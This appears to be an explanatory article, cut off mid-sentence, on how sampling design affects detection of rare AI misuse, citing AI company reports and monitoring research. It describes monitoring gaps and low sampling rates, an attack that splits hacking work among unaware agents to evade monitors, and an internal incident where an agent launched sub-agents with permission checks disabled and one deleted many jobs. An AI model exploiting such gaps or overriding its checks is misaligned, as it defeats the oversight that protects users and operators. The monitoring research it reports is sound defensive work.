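# How sampling choices affect the detection of rare misuse of AI systems

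## What does a misuse monitor sample, and what must its designer choose?

Misuse monitoring means searching an AI system's records for people who use the system to cause harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or running propaganda campaigns. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, log what users ask and what the models answer. These logs are too large for anyone to read in full. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's automatic checks have to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). A person or a strong model can carefully examine only a small part of this traffic, so the monitor's designer has to choose which part.

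That decision is a sampling problem that other fields have also faced. A bank cannot investigate every card payment, and a health service cannot test everyone every week for a rare disease. People who misuse AI systems, like people who commit fraud, have reasons to avoid being sampled.

### What the logs contain

The smallest item in a log is a message, either one request from a user or one reply from the model. When the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with software tools, the log also holds the commands it issues and their results. Messages make up a conversation, which companies and researchers also call a session, a transcript or a context. Each conversation belongs to an account, which has details such as an email address, a means of payment and the network addresses its owner logs in from. Accounts controlled by the same person or organisation form a group.

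Logs don't record the group directly, so investigators infer it from traces that accounts share. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, includes several such inferences. In one case, investigators traced an account's logins to proxies (relay servers that hide a user's address) that a banned "account farm" had also used.

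In practice, these levels do not always nest neatly. The account with the proxies was a reseller's relay, which passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days, and one of them produced, in about an hour, the grant application on poxviruses that drew Anthropic's attention. Thieves who use a company's stolen access keys create a similar mixture, because their requests arrive among those of the legitimate owner. A single operator can also use many accounts, as one in Bangladesh did when it rotated through 29 of them to produce fabricated news. Similarly, one project can span many conversations. A weapons-engineering cell in northern Yemen split its work over many sessions so that no single one revealed the purpose.

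Because of these mismatches, it helps to name what a monitor ultimately has to find. A *campaign* is all the conversations that serve one harmful purpose, no matter whose accounts they run through.

A monitor also cannot sample conversations that were never stored. Some services run under "zero data retention", which means the provider does not keep the content of conversations. Anthropic describes a platform for virologists that used such a service to hide what its users were asking.

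### From blocking to full review

In *real-time blocking*, a check runs while the user waits and can stop the reply. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers, here language models trained to recognise forbidden content, that check Claude's inputs and outputs. They stop replies that would give real help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The check must be fast and use little compute because it delays every user, and each false alarm interrupts harmless work.

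*Offline monitoring* examines the logs after the response has gone out, so it can't stop that response. But it can use slower and larger models, which Anthropic gives as the reason offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones. It can also bring together conversations that took place weeks apart.

A second distinction is between screens and full review, which takes much more compute or labour. A *screen* is an automatic test that an operator runs on all or most traffic to decide what to examine more closely. In *full review*, a strong model or a person examines whatever the operator has sampled or the screen has flagged. (Statisticians call the combination two-stage screening.) A screen can run live or offline, and the same classifier can both block and screen traffic. Most screens judge each conversation separately, while a *stateful monitor* keeps evidence from earlier conversations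 or other accounts and uses it in later judgements.

A case from May 2026 shows how reviewing a blocked request can uncover a wider campaign. Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. As far as the company could tell, the classifier had stopped every exchange connected with the request. Reviewers still looked further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found that the request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve covert access to its models. The company banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

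### Why rarity is hard

Two rates describe the quality of a test. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of true misuse that the test flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless units that it flags, where a unit is whatever the test judges as one item. To work out what share of the flags are correct, a reviewer also needs the *base rate*, the true share of units that are misuse.

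A fictitious AI service has 10 million conversations a day from 2 million accounts, and 1 conversation in 100,000 is misuse. The operator's screen has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. Each day it flags 95 of the 100 misuse conversations, along with about 50,000 of the other 9,999,900. A flagged conversation therefore has roughly a 1 in 527 chance of being misuse.

The general formula, with *p* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *q* for the false positive rate, is

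share of flags that are correct = *sp* / (*sp* + *q*(1 − *p*)).

A flag still multiplies the odds that a conversation is misuse by *s*/*q*, here 0.95/0.005 = 190. But the starting odds were so low that a flag alone is far from enough to act on. An operator who closed accounts based only on flags would act on more than 500 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

The formula also shows that improvement would have to come mainly from a lower false positive rate. Perfect sensitivity would add only five correct flags a day, while halving the false positive rate would remove 25,000 of the 50,000 false ones. For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000, more than 500 times lower than the screen's 0.5%.

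Published test results need this arithmetic before anyone applies them to real traffic. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary monitor, which scores one conversation at a time, catches essentially all attacks that fit within a single conversation, at a false positive rate of 5% per session. On the fictitious service, that rate means half a million false flags a day. The paper's test streams also contained far more misuse than 1 in 100,000, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. About two in three of the 95% screen's flags would be correct at 100 harmless conversations to one, but only one in 527 at 100,000 to one. Brown and colleagues found a related effect in their own tests, as the advantage of their proposed stateful monitor narrowed when the harmless background grew very large.

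Both rates also need a stated unit. In the same experiments, a campaign counts as caught when the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, whereas the false positive rate is a share of harmless conversations. A long campaign gives a monitor many chances to catch it, so sensitivity can be high per campaign but low per conversation. Two monitors with 80% sensitivity may perform very differently if one figure counts campaigns and the other counts conversations.

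### Two purposes of a sample

Suppose the operator of the fictitious service can fully review 20,000 conversations a day, or 0.2% of the total. The best way to allocate these reviews depends on what the sample is for.

One purpose of monitoring is to find cases to act on, so that the operator can close accounts, repair safeguards and warn victims. The other is to estimate how common misuse is (its base rate, or *prevalence*). An operator needs this estimate to know whether a problem is growing or whether a new safeguard has made any difference. Anthropic says it monitors beyond single prompts and accounts to understand the prevalence of particular harms and to identify more sophisticated attack patterns. Its 2025 safeguards report similarly describes using offline monitoring to identify the jailbreaks (prompting techniques that get round a model's safeguards) that people are using and to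 measure the rate at which they discover new ones.

A sample that is good for finding misuse can be bad for estimating its rate, and vice versa. Suppose reviewers open 20,000 conversations a day. If they choose them at random from the day's 50,095 flagged conversations, they will find about 38 cases of misuse. They would find an average of only one case every five days if they chose at random from all traffic. Treating the rate in the flagged sample as the rate for all traffic, however, would overstate misuse by a factor of 190. The sample from all traffic gives the right rate on average, but it contains so few cases that the estimate is very rough. One sample can serve both purposes only if the operator knows each conversation's chance of being included.

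The same caution applies to published collections of cases. Anthropic states that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They are good evidence of what campaigns can look like but tell us almost nothing about how many there are.

### The four choices

The *sampling fraction*, *f*, is the share of traffic that the operator examines at each layer. On the fictitious service, *f* is 1 for the screen, which runs on everything, and 0.002 for full review. A company that says it monitors all of its traffic is usually describing only the screen.

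The *checking interval* is the time between one look at the logs and the next. It affects *detection delay*, the time, or the number of harmful steps, between the start of a campaign and its discovery. If an operator checks the logs once a week, a campaign that begins just after one check will run for almost a week before anybody could notice it, however good the test. Counting steps is sometimes more natural than counting hours or days, because an agent can do a great deal in one hour. Brown and colleagues count the attacker's turns before the monitor flags a harmful one, so a monitor that refuses the first harmful turn has a delay of zero.

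The *window* is the stretch of past activity that a reviewer or a model considers together. Its length is separate from how often reviews take place. An operator could, for example, run a review every hour and consider the whole preceding month each time. Window length matters because an effort that develops over weeks may be hard to notice in any one day's logs. In one exercise, Anthropic looked back over a month of use linked to the institutions of hostile states. Investigators identified about 35 separate research projects, the majority of them harmless civilian work and a few with clear potential for misuse.

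Finally, the designer must choose the *unit*, which is what the operator draws and judges as one item: a message, a conversation, an account or a group of accounts. The unit is easy to confuse with the window because a monitor can judge a small item using a larger context. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates the two in its experiments. Its baseline monitor receives only the current message and scores it. Its "sequential" monitor also scores messages but receives the entire conversation up to that point, so it has the same unit with a different window. Another variant receives the full conversation but scores only the model's own actions, not what tools and other outside systems returned.

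Examining larger units, such as whole accounts, can reveal misuse that is not apparent in single interactions. Anthropic's investigators give the example of a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to obtain goods for Russian defence customers. The requests were for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, and each seemed mundane by itself. For such cases, the company has a technique called hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble across the account. Anthropic uses it to spot behaviour that may appear to break the rules only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations.

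The drawback is the amount of reading. An average account on the fictitious service has five conversations a day, or 35 a week. If a reviewer had to read all 35, and each counted as one conversation against the daily budget of 20,000, the budget would cover about 570 accounts. Summaries would reduce the reading, but they might omit the detail that reveals misuse.

### Three shapes of misuse

Which settings work best depends on how a campaign is spread over time and over accounts. Three shapes cover most of the difficulty.

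In *bursty* misuse, a campaign takes only hours. In a case from Anthropic's 2026 report, an affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters took about 34 hours to collect over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers of a breached software company. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

*Coordinated* misuse spreads a campaign over many accounts. The same report describes a campaign to copy Claude's reasoning into models owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, and attributes it to operators affiliated with the company. The campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

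*Slow* misuse stretches over weeks or months. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes an Iranian operation that placed nearly 100 articles, or one or two a week, under the names of seven invented journalists between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI calls the operation "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

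A real campaign can fit more than one pattern. The Alibaba effort was coordinated, but it also lasted for months and peaked at about 850 exchanges per account per day. Traffic that heavy can stand out even to a monitor that looks at one account at a time. A campaign that uses each account only lightly is harder to detect. Brown and colleagues built an attack on this principle. A coordinating model breaks a hacking task into pieces, presents each piece as ordinary engineering work, and gives it to a separate agent that does not know the overall task. An ordinary monitor caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds.

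### Three campaigns for comparison

To compare monitors on equal terms, suppose the fictitious service faces three campaigns, one of each shape. All the figures are invented.

| | Campaign A (bursty) | Campaign B (coordinated) | Campaign C (slow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1 | 300 | 1 |
| Conversations per account | 300 | 1 | 52 |
| Conversations in all | 300 | 300 | 52 |
| Duration | 6 hours | 1 week | 26 weeks |
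| Pace | 50 an hour | about 43 a day | 2 a week |

A and B contain the same number of conversations, so if a monitor catches one more easily than the other, the cause is how the conversations are arranged.

Campaign A's account is easy to notice while it is active, because it holds 50 conversations an hour when the average account holds five a day. In Campaign B, no account does anything unusual, and a reviewer who opens one of its conversations sees 1/300 of the plan. Campaign C most resembles the weapons threat that Anthropic had in mind in 2025, in which someone without expertise needs dozens of queries over weeks or months. Its account holds two conversations a week, compared with an average of 35.

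Each campaign changes the base rate differently. If the service has 100 misuse conversations on an ordinary day, Campaign A raises the number to 400 for one day, and Campaign B raises it to about 143 a day for a week. Campaign C adds two conversations a week to a daily total that varies by about ten through chance alone.

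## How much traffic must be examined to catch something rare?

If the operator of the fictitious service picks its 20,000 daily reviews at random, each conversation has a 0.2% chance of being reviewed. A campaign is easier to find than a single conversation, because reviewers need to open only one of its conversations to have a chance of noticing it.

### The chance of touching a campaign

It is easiest to start with the chance of missing everything. One conversation stays out of the sample with probability 1 − *f*. If the operator draws each conversation independently, two conversations both stay out with probability (1 − *f*)², and all *m* conversations of a campaign stay out with probability (1 − *f*)ᵐ. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is therefore

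chance of touching the campaign = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ.

Here *m* counts only visible conversations, those in which a careful reader could find some sign of misuse. If all 300 conversations of Campaign A are visible, the chance that at least one appears in the sample is 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or 45%. Campaign C, with 52 conversations, has only a 10% chance of appearing, even though reviewers have half a year to find it.

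| Sampling fraction | Reviews a day | Campaign A or B (300 conversations) | Campaign C (52 conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2,000 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.2% | 20,000 | 45% | 10% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 95% | 41% |
| 5% | 500,000 | over 99.9% | 93% |

Campaigns A and B share a column because the formula doesn't depend on when conversations take place or which accounts they come from. Sampling whole accounts would change this. A reviewer who finds one conversation from Campaign A can open the rest of the account and find 299 more, whereas an account in Campaign B contains no others from the campaign. Campaign B may also have fewer conversations that look suspicious. If only 30 of its 300 do, the chance of sampling at least one of them falls to 6%.

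The formula also gives the campaign size needed for a given chance of detection. At *f* = 0.2%, a campaign has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample if it has ln 0.05 / ln 0.998, or about 1,500, visible conversations. When *f* is small, the chance of missing every campaign conversation is close to e⁻ᶠᵐ, where *fm* is the average number of them in the sample. This chance drops to 5% when *fm* is about 3. Campaign A puts an average of only 0.6 conversations into the sample. To raise that to 3, the operator would have to review 1% of traffic, five times as much as it does now. Campaign C would require reviewing 5.6%, or 28 times as much.

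If a service grows without hiring more reviewers, it becomes less likely to catch rare misuse. If traffic doubled to 20 million conversations a day and the number reviewed stayed at 20,000, the chance of sampling at least one conversation from Campaign A would fall from 45% to 26%.

### Missed signs and scattered pieces

So far, a reviewer who opens a visible conversation always recognises it. If reviewers recognise it only with probability *s*, their sensitivity, then each conversation leads to a detection with probability *fs*, and the formula becomes

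chance of detecting the campaign = 1 − (1 − *fs*)ᵐ.

With a sensitivity of 50%, the chance of detecting Campaign A is 26%, and reaching a 95% chance requires about 3,000 visible conversations. Halving the sensitivity reduces the chance of detection as much as halving the sample.

This version assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent, which is optimistic because someone who disguises one request well will probably disguise the next one in the same way. Suppose the 50% is an average over two kinds of campaign, half of them obvious to every reviewer and half so well disguised that no reviewer recognises them. For a campaign of 3,000 conversations, the formula gives a 95% chance of detection, but the true chance is 50%, and more sampling would not raise it.

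Some campaigns only become recognisable when a reviewer has several pieces. The number of pieces in the sample follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of drawing at least two is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ − *mf*(1 − *f*)ᵐ⁻¹.

The last term removes the cases with exactly one piece. For 300 conversations at *f* = 0.2%, the chance of drawing at least two pieces is 12%, compared with 45% for at least one and 2.3% for at least three. A campaign would need about 2,400 conversations for the operator to have a 95% chance of drawing at least two pieces, and about 3,150 for at least three. These figures assume that someone notices that the pieces belong together. Three pieces of Campaign B might reach three different reviewers on three different days, among the 140,000 conversations the team reads that week.

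### The rule of three

Reviewers often find no misuse in a sample, and the operator wants to know how common it could still be. If the base rate is *p*, the probability that *n* random reads are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After *n* reads without a hit, the base rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 95% describes how the method performs over many samples. If the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, at most 5 samples in 100 would be clean.

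If reviewers read 20,000 conversations in a day and find no misuse, the upper limit on the base rate is 1.5 in 10,000. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that allows up to 1,500 cases of misuse a day. The fictitious service has 100 a day, so reviewers will find nothing on about four days in five. A full week of reviews with no misuse found lowers the limit to about 214 cases a day.

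A longer period helps less than it seems to, because it lowers the limit the operator can put on the daily rate of misuse but not on the total. If half a year of sampling finds no misuse, the operator could say that misuse averaged fewer than about 8 conversations a day, but that still allows up to 1,500 over the 26 weeks. Campaign C could have taken place 28 times within that total. The limit on the total is 3/*f* for any period, because the rule of three and the detection formula are the same equation solved for different unknowns.

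The rule applies only when there are no hits. With one hit, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and with two, to about 6.3/*n*.

### Showing freedom from disease

Veterinary epidemiologists use this reasoning when a farmer or a government wants to show that animals are free of a disease. Short of testing every animal with a perfect test, they can't establish that none is infected. They therefore choose a *design prevalence*, the lowest rate of infection that the survey has to be able to detect. For a design prevalence *p*\* and 95% confidence, the number of animals to test is

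*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*\*).

At a design prevalence of 2%, this gives 149 animals. A small herd needs fewer, because every animal tested leaves fewer in which the infection could hide. If the herd has *N* animals, of which *D* would be infected at the design prevalence, a good approximation is

*n* ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/*D*)) × (*N* − (*D* − 1)/2).

In a herd of 500, a 2% infection rate means 10 infected animals, so the survey needs about 129 tests. Correcting for population size makes almost no difference on a service with millions of conversations a day, but it could save work when an operator wants to clear one customer's traffic.

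Imperfect tests require two further corrections. If the test detects only a fraction *s* of infected animals (its sensitivity), *sp*\* replaces *p*\* in the first formula. A sensitivity of 80% raises the required sample from 149 to 186.

False positives are a much bigger problem. Suppose the fictitious operator wants to rule out a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and its reviewers have a sensitivity of 80%. If they never raised a false alarm, about 37,400 clean reads would be enough, which is two days' work. But if they wrongly flag 1 harmless conversation in 1,000, even a service with no misuse would produce flags, so the operator can't require zero flags. It has to set a cut-off for the number of flags and choose a sample large enough to distinguish a clean service from one with misuse at the design prevalence. Keeping both kinds of error to 5% takes about 1.8 million reads, or three months of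 the budget. In a sample of that size, reviewers would raise an average of 1,763 flags on the clean service and 1,903 on the other.

Veterinarians usually avoid this by giving every animal that tests positive a second, more specific test, and an operator could similarly have a second reviewer check whatever the first one flags. If the second reviewer has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently, the two together wrongly flag only 1 in a million. But they also recognise only 64% of true cases instead of 80%, so the sample has to grow to about 46,800, which is still a small fraction of 1.8 million.

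The method fits misuse poorly in one respect, because misuse has no natural minimum rate. A contagious disease that enters a herd soon spreads to many of its animals, so a survey can reasonably ignore very low rates. Campaign C, by contrast, stays at two conversations a week however long the operator waits, and a design prevalence low enough to include it would be about 1 in 35 million.

### What a clean sample is worth

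A clean sample is more reassuring if it was more likely to find any misuse that occurred. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that a campaign like A took place yesterday. At *f* = 0.2%, a clean sample lowers that chance only to 35%, because the sample would miss such a campaign more than half the time. At *f* = 1%, a clean sample lowers it to about 5%.

A clean sample is also evidence only about the traffic the operator drew it from and the kinds of misuse that reviewers can recognise. It goes out of date, because a new misuse campaign can start soon after the sample is reviewed. Veterinarians discount old surveys for the same reason, since an infected animal may have arrived in the meantime.

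### The sampling rates at Anthropic

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its own internal use of AI. The monitors look for misbehaviour by the models, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging a task, not for misuse by customers. But the appendix does show what sampling fractions a large AI company has chosen in practice.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a shortened version of the description, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from the security blog ai.rud.is, gives the same rates. Most of these rates concern *completions* (single outputs from a model) and *scaffolds* (the software that lets a model act as an agent). The last column below applies the detection formula, assuming the company draws items independently.

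| Internal traffic | Share examined | Items needed for a 95% chance of sampling one |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with written-out reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | all | 1 |
| Prompts and completions with potentially impactful tool use, from the most common coding scaffolds | 25% | 11 |
| Other completions with written-out reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
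| All traffic | 0.02%, not consistently | about 15,000 |

The company examines most heavily the traffic in which an agent could do the most damage. Uneven sampling rates make sense for finding cases, but anyone estimating prevalence from the results needs to correct for them. If a model misbehaves 20 times, the chance of catching at least one instance is 99.7% at a 25% sampling rate, 64% at 5%, 4% at 0.2% and 0.4% at 0.02%.

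These differences matter to Anthropic's case that the risk is low. A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, summarises the report's argument that a model that set out to do harm would probably try many times, many of the attempts would fall on monitored traffic, and the company would probably detect at least one. This argument, which restates the detection formula, holds up well for the first rows of the table, where a few dozen attempts are plenty, and poorly for the last two. The post also points out that much of the wider case relies on the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is none. Such evidence is very weak when only 0.02% of traffic is sampled.

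After sampling, a second stage filters out common false positives and summarises what remains, and researchers then read about 50 agent runs a week. According to thezvi, the second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185 but loses many true positives, in two cases the majority. If the whole process recognised 40% of the misuse it sampled (an invented figure), a 95% chance of detection at the 25% rate would take 29 items instead of 11. thezvi considers these losses tolerable if they are random and a problem if they follow a pattern. The arithmetic supports this, because a larger sample can make up for random losses but not for a type of misuse that the process always misses.

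Some traffic had no chance of selection. The monitoring skips steps in which the model uses no tools, on the theory that they can't be dangerous, and thezvi objects that a monitor should never leave such safe zones. ai.rud.is describes another gap, in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff learned of the activity from the deletion. A small random sample of all traffic would close such gaps in principle, but at 0.02% it would mostly catch behaviour that recurs thousands of times.

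ai.rud.is makes a more striking claim about the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". All of them, it states, happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. That would be a neat demonstration of the formula, but Anthropic's own account gives it no support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places three of the incidents in an outside evaluator's test environment, where a configuration error had left models connected to the internet. Another occurred in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing. Anthropic does say that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It gives no rate for that sample.

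Sampling would have been a poor way to find these incidents in any case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. If each incident took up one transcript, a 0.2% sample would have had a 0.6% chance of including any of them. A 95% chance of including at least one would have required reading 63% of the transcripts. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents, so the rates in the table describe the system as it was in summer 2026.

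### Forecasting what a small sample cannot contain

The rule of three uses only a yes-or-no result from each conversation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses more information from each one. It considers a developer who, before releasing a model, has tested perhaps 1,000 queries without a harmful answer and wants to know what will happen over 100,000. By the rule of three, harmful answers could still make up as much as 0.3% of the total, or 300 in 100,000. That limit is the same however close the model came to giving a harmful answer during testing.

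A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that produces a refusal today may produce dangerous instructions on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given query produces the behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If query *i* has elicitation probability *pᵢ*, and each of *n* queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

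1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*).

This is the detection formula again, but with a different probability for each item. A few queries with unusually high probabilities often account for much of the risk, and a small test is unlikely to include the worst of them.

The method therefore uses the worst queries in the test to estimate how bad the worst would be in a larger set. It converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

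As an invented example, suppose that the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent to two-thirds of its previous size. The forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460, and for the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly not have elicited the behavior even once.

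Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each, made forecasts from small subsets, and compared them with what larger subsets contained. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, though some misses were much larger. Across all combinations of models and sample sizes, their forecasts of the worst query were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

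Designers of monitors should be careful with these results. Most of the experiments measured how likely the model was to produce a particular dangerous sentence or keyword, a proxy for the share of useful answers that takes less computation. Because the line depends on ten queries, a different test set can move it considerably. The method also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt, whereas real users change their approach when one fails. Most importantly, the forecast covers only how a model responds to harmful requests, not how many people will make them or whether 300 such requests belong to one campaign.

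Small elicitation probabilities take many samples to measure. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts will usually produce none, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.6%, which is 60 times the true probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by using *importance sampling*. They sample from an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. On benchmarks of misuse and misalignment, the estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

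## How can a sample favour suspicious traffic and still measure honestly?

An operator can use one sample both to find misuse and to estimate its rate by giving every conversation some chance of review, giving suspicious ones a higher chance, and recording each conversation's chance.

### Sampling suspicious traffic more heavily

The simplest design of this kind is *stratified sampling*, in which the operator divides the traffic into groups (strata) and samples each group at its own rate. Suppose the operator of the fictitious service puts the 50,095 conversations that its screen flags each day in one stratum and the other 9,949,905 in a second. It uses 18,000 of its 20,000 daily reviews on flagged conversations and 2,000 on the rest. A flagged conversation has a 36% chance of review, and an unflagged one has a 1 in 4,975 chance. If reviewers recognise all the misuse in the conversations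 they read, they find about 34 cases a day, compared with 38 if they read only flagged conversations.

Survey statisticians call a design *two-phase* when it uses a quick measurement of many units (here, the screen) to choose which units get a more thorough one (here, full review). If the screen produces a risk score, the operator can also skip strata and make each conversation's chance of review proportional to its score. This is a form of *sampling with probability proportional to size*, which surveys have long used to give large clusters, such as big towns, a higher chance of selection than small ones.

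The benefit for a given campaign depends on how the screen classifies its conversations. The table gives the chance that reviewers open at least one of a campaign's conversations under the stratified design, assuming the screen classifies each conversation independently.

| Share of the campaign's conversations that the screen flags | Campaign A or B (300 conversations) | Campaign C (52 conversations) |
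|---|---|---|
| 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5%, the same as for harmless traffic | 45% | 10% |
| None | 6% | 1% |

The middle row matches a purely random sample of 20,000, because the average harmless conversation still has a 0.2% chance of review. A campaign gains from this design only if its conversations look less suspicious than ordinary traffic. Someone who can test requests against the screen might be able to make them look that way.

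### Correcting the estimate with weights

To estimate prevalence from such a sample, the operator counts each case of misuse as 1 divided by its chance of selection. If conversation *j* has selection chance *πⱼ*, and *yⱼ* is 1 for misuse and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

estimated total = sum of *yⱼ*/*πⱼ* over the sampled conversations.

Statisticians call this the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*. It is right on average because a misuse conversation with probability *πⱼ* of being sampled counts as 1/*πⱼ* if sampled and 0 otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore *πⱼ* × 1/*πⱼ* = 1, whatever the value of *πⱼ*.

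In the stratified example, each case from the flagged stratum counts as about 2.8 and each case from the unflagged stratum as 4,975. The 34 flagged cases therefore add up to about 95, the true number of misuse conversations in the flagged stratum. The screen misses another five a day, and one of these turns up in the sample about once in a thousand days. The estimate is close to 95 on most days but jumps above 5,000 on that rare day, which brings the long-run average to the correct 100.

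These jumps account for nearly all of the uncertainty. The daily estimate has a standard deviation of about 158, but the flagged stratum alone would give 13. A purely random sample of the same size would have a standard deviation of 224, so the stratified sample finds about 170 times as many cases but gives only a moderately more precise estimate.

A related formula, the *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator*, applies when the operator makes *n* separate draws and can draw the same item twice. If *dⱼ* is the chance of picking item *j* on one draw, the estimate is the average of *yⱼ*/*dⱼ* over the draws. Suppose four conversations have risk scores of 6, 2, 1 and 1, so their chances of being picked on a single draw are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The first two are misuse. The draw gives an estimate of 1/0.6 = 1.67 if it picks the first, 1/0.2 = 5 if it picks the second, and 0 otherwise. The average estimate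 is 0.6 × 1.67 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, the true number of misuse conversations.

The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* gives the variance of the estimator, where *Y* is the true total:

variance = (1/*n*) × sum of *dⱼ*(*yⱼ*/*dⱼ* − *Y*)² over all items.

In this example, the variance of the estimate from one draw is 2.7, compared with 4 if all four conversations had equal chances. If the first and third conversations were the misuse, the variance would rise to 7.7, because the third would count as 10 whenever it was drawn, but the estimate would still average 2. A risk score can make the estimate steadier or more erratic, depending on how good the score is, but it doesn't bias the estimate as long as every item has a chance above zero. Hansen and Hurwitz (1949), in *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling*, gave a method for finding the selection chances that minimise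 the variance at a fixed cost.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run every day for over a year at Pinterest, the image-sharing service. It measures the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. If item *j* gets *vⱼ* views in a day, and *yⱼ* is 1 when it breaks the policy, then

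prevalence = (sum of *vⱼyⱼ*) / (sum of *vⱼ*), over all items.

The system first gives every item a sampling weight, using a risk score *rⱼ* from Pinterest's existing safety models:

*wⱼ* = *vⱼᵃ* × (*rⱼᵇ* + *ε*).

The exponents *a* and *b* control how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and Pinterest sets both to 1 in production. The small constant *ε* is a floor that keeps items with very low scores in the draw. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content isn't left out.

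A floor can be too low to be much use in practice. The researchers set *ε* to one in a million in their simulations. If two items had equal views, the one with a score of 0 would then be a million times less likely to be picked than the one with a score of 1, and would count a million times as much if picked. They advise placing the floor just below the lowest scores that actually occur.

The system then draws its sample as the records stream past, because a day's traffic can involve tens of millions of items. For each item, it generates a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and computes the key −log(*u*)/*wⱼ*, where *wⱼ* is the item's weight. It keeps the *n* items with the smallest keys so far, so it only has to hold *n* items in memory. Doubling an item's weight halves its key, which makes the item more likely to stay. The system also saves the largest key it kept, *τ*, to calculate each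 item's chance of inclusion, which is approximately 1 − e^(−*wⱼτ*).

A language model that can process images then labels the sampled items. It receives each item with a description of the policy and an expert-reviewed prompt, and returns a label, a reason and a level of confidence. Before Pinterest launches a new metric, the model must do well enough on a "gold set" labelled by policy experts, and its results must be close to a majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people keep checking a random part of the daily sample. The risk score affects only which items the model receives and is never used as a label. The model's labels cost about 95% less than human review, so Pinterest can measure daily instead of monthly or quarterly.

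For the estimate itself, Dobi and colleagues use a ratio version of the Hansen–Hurwitz formula:

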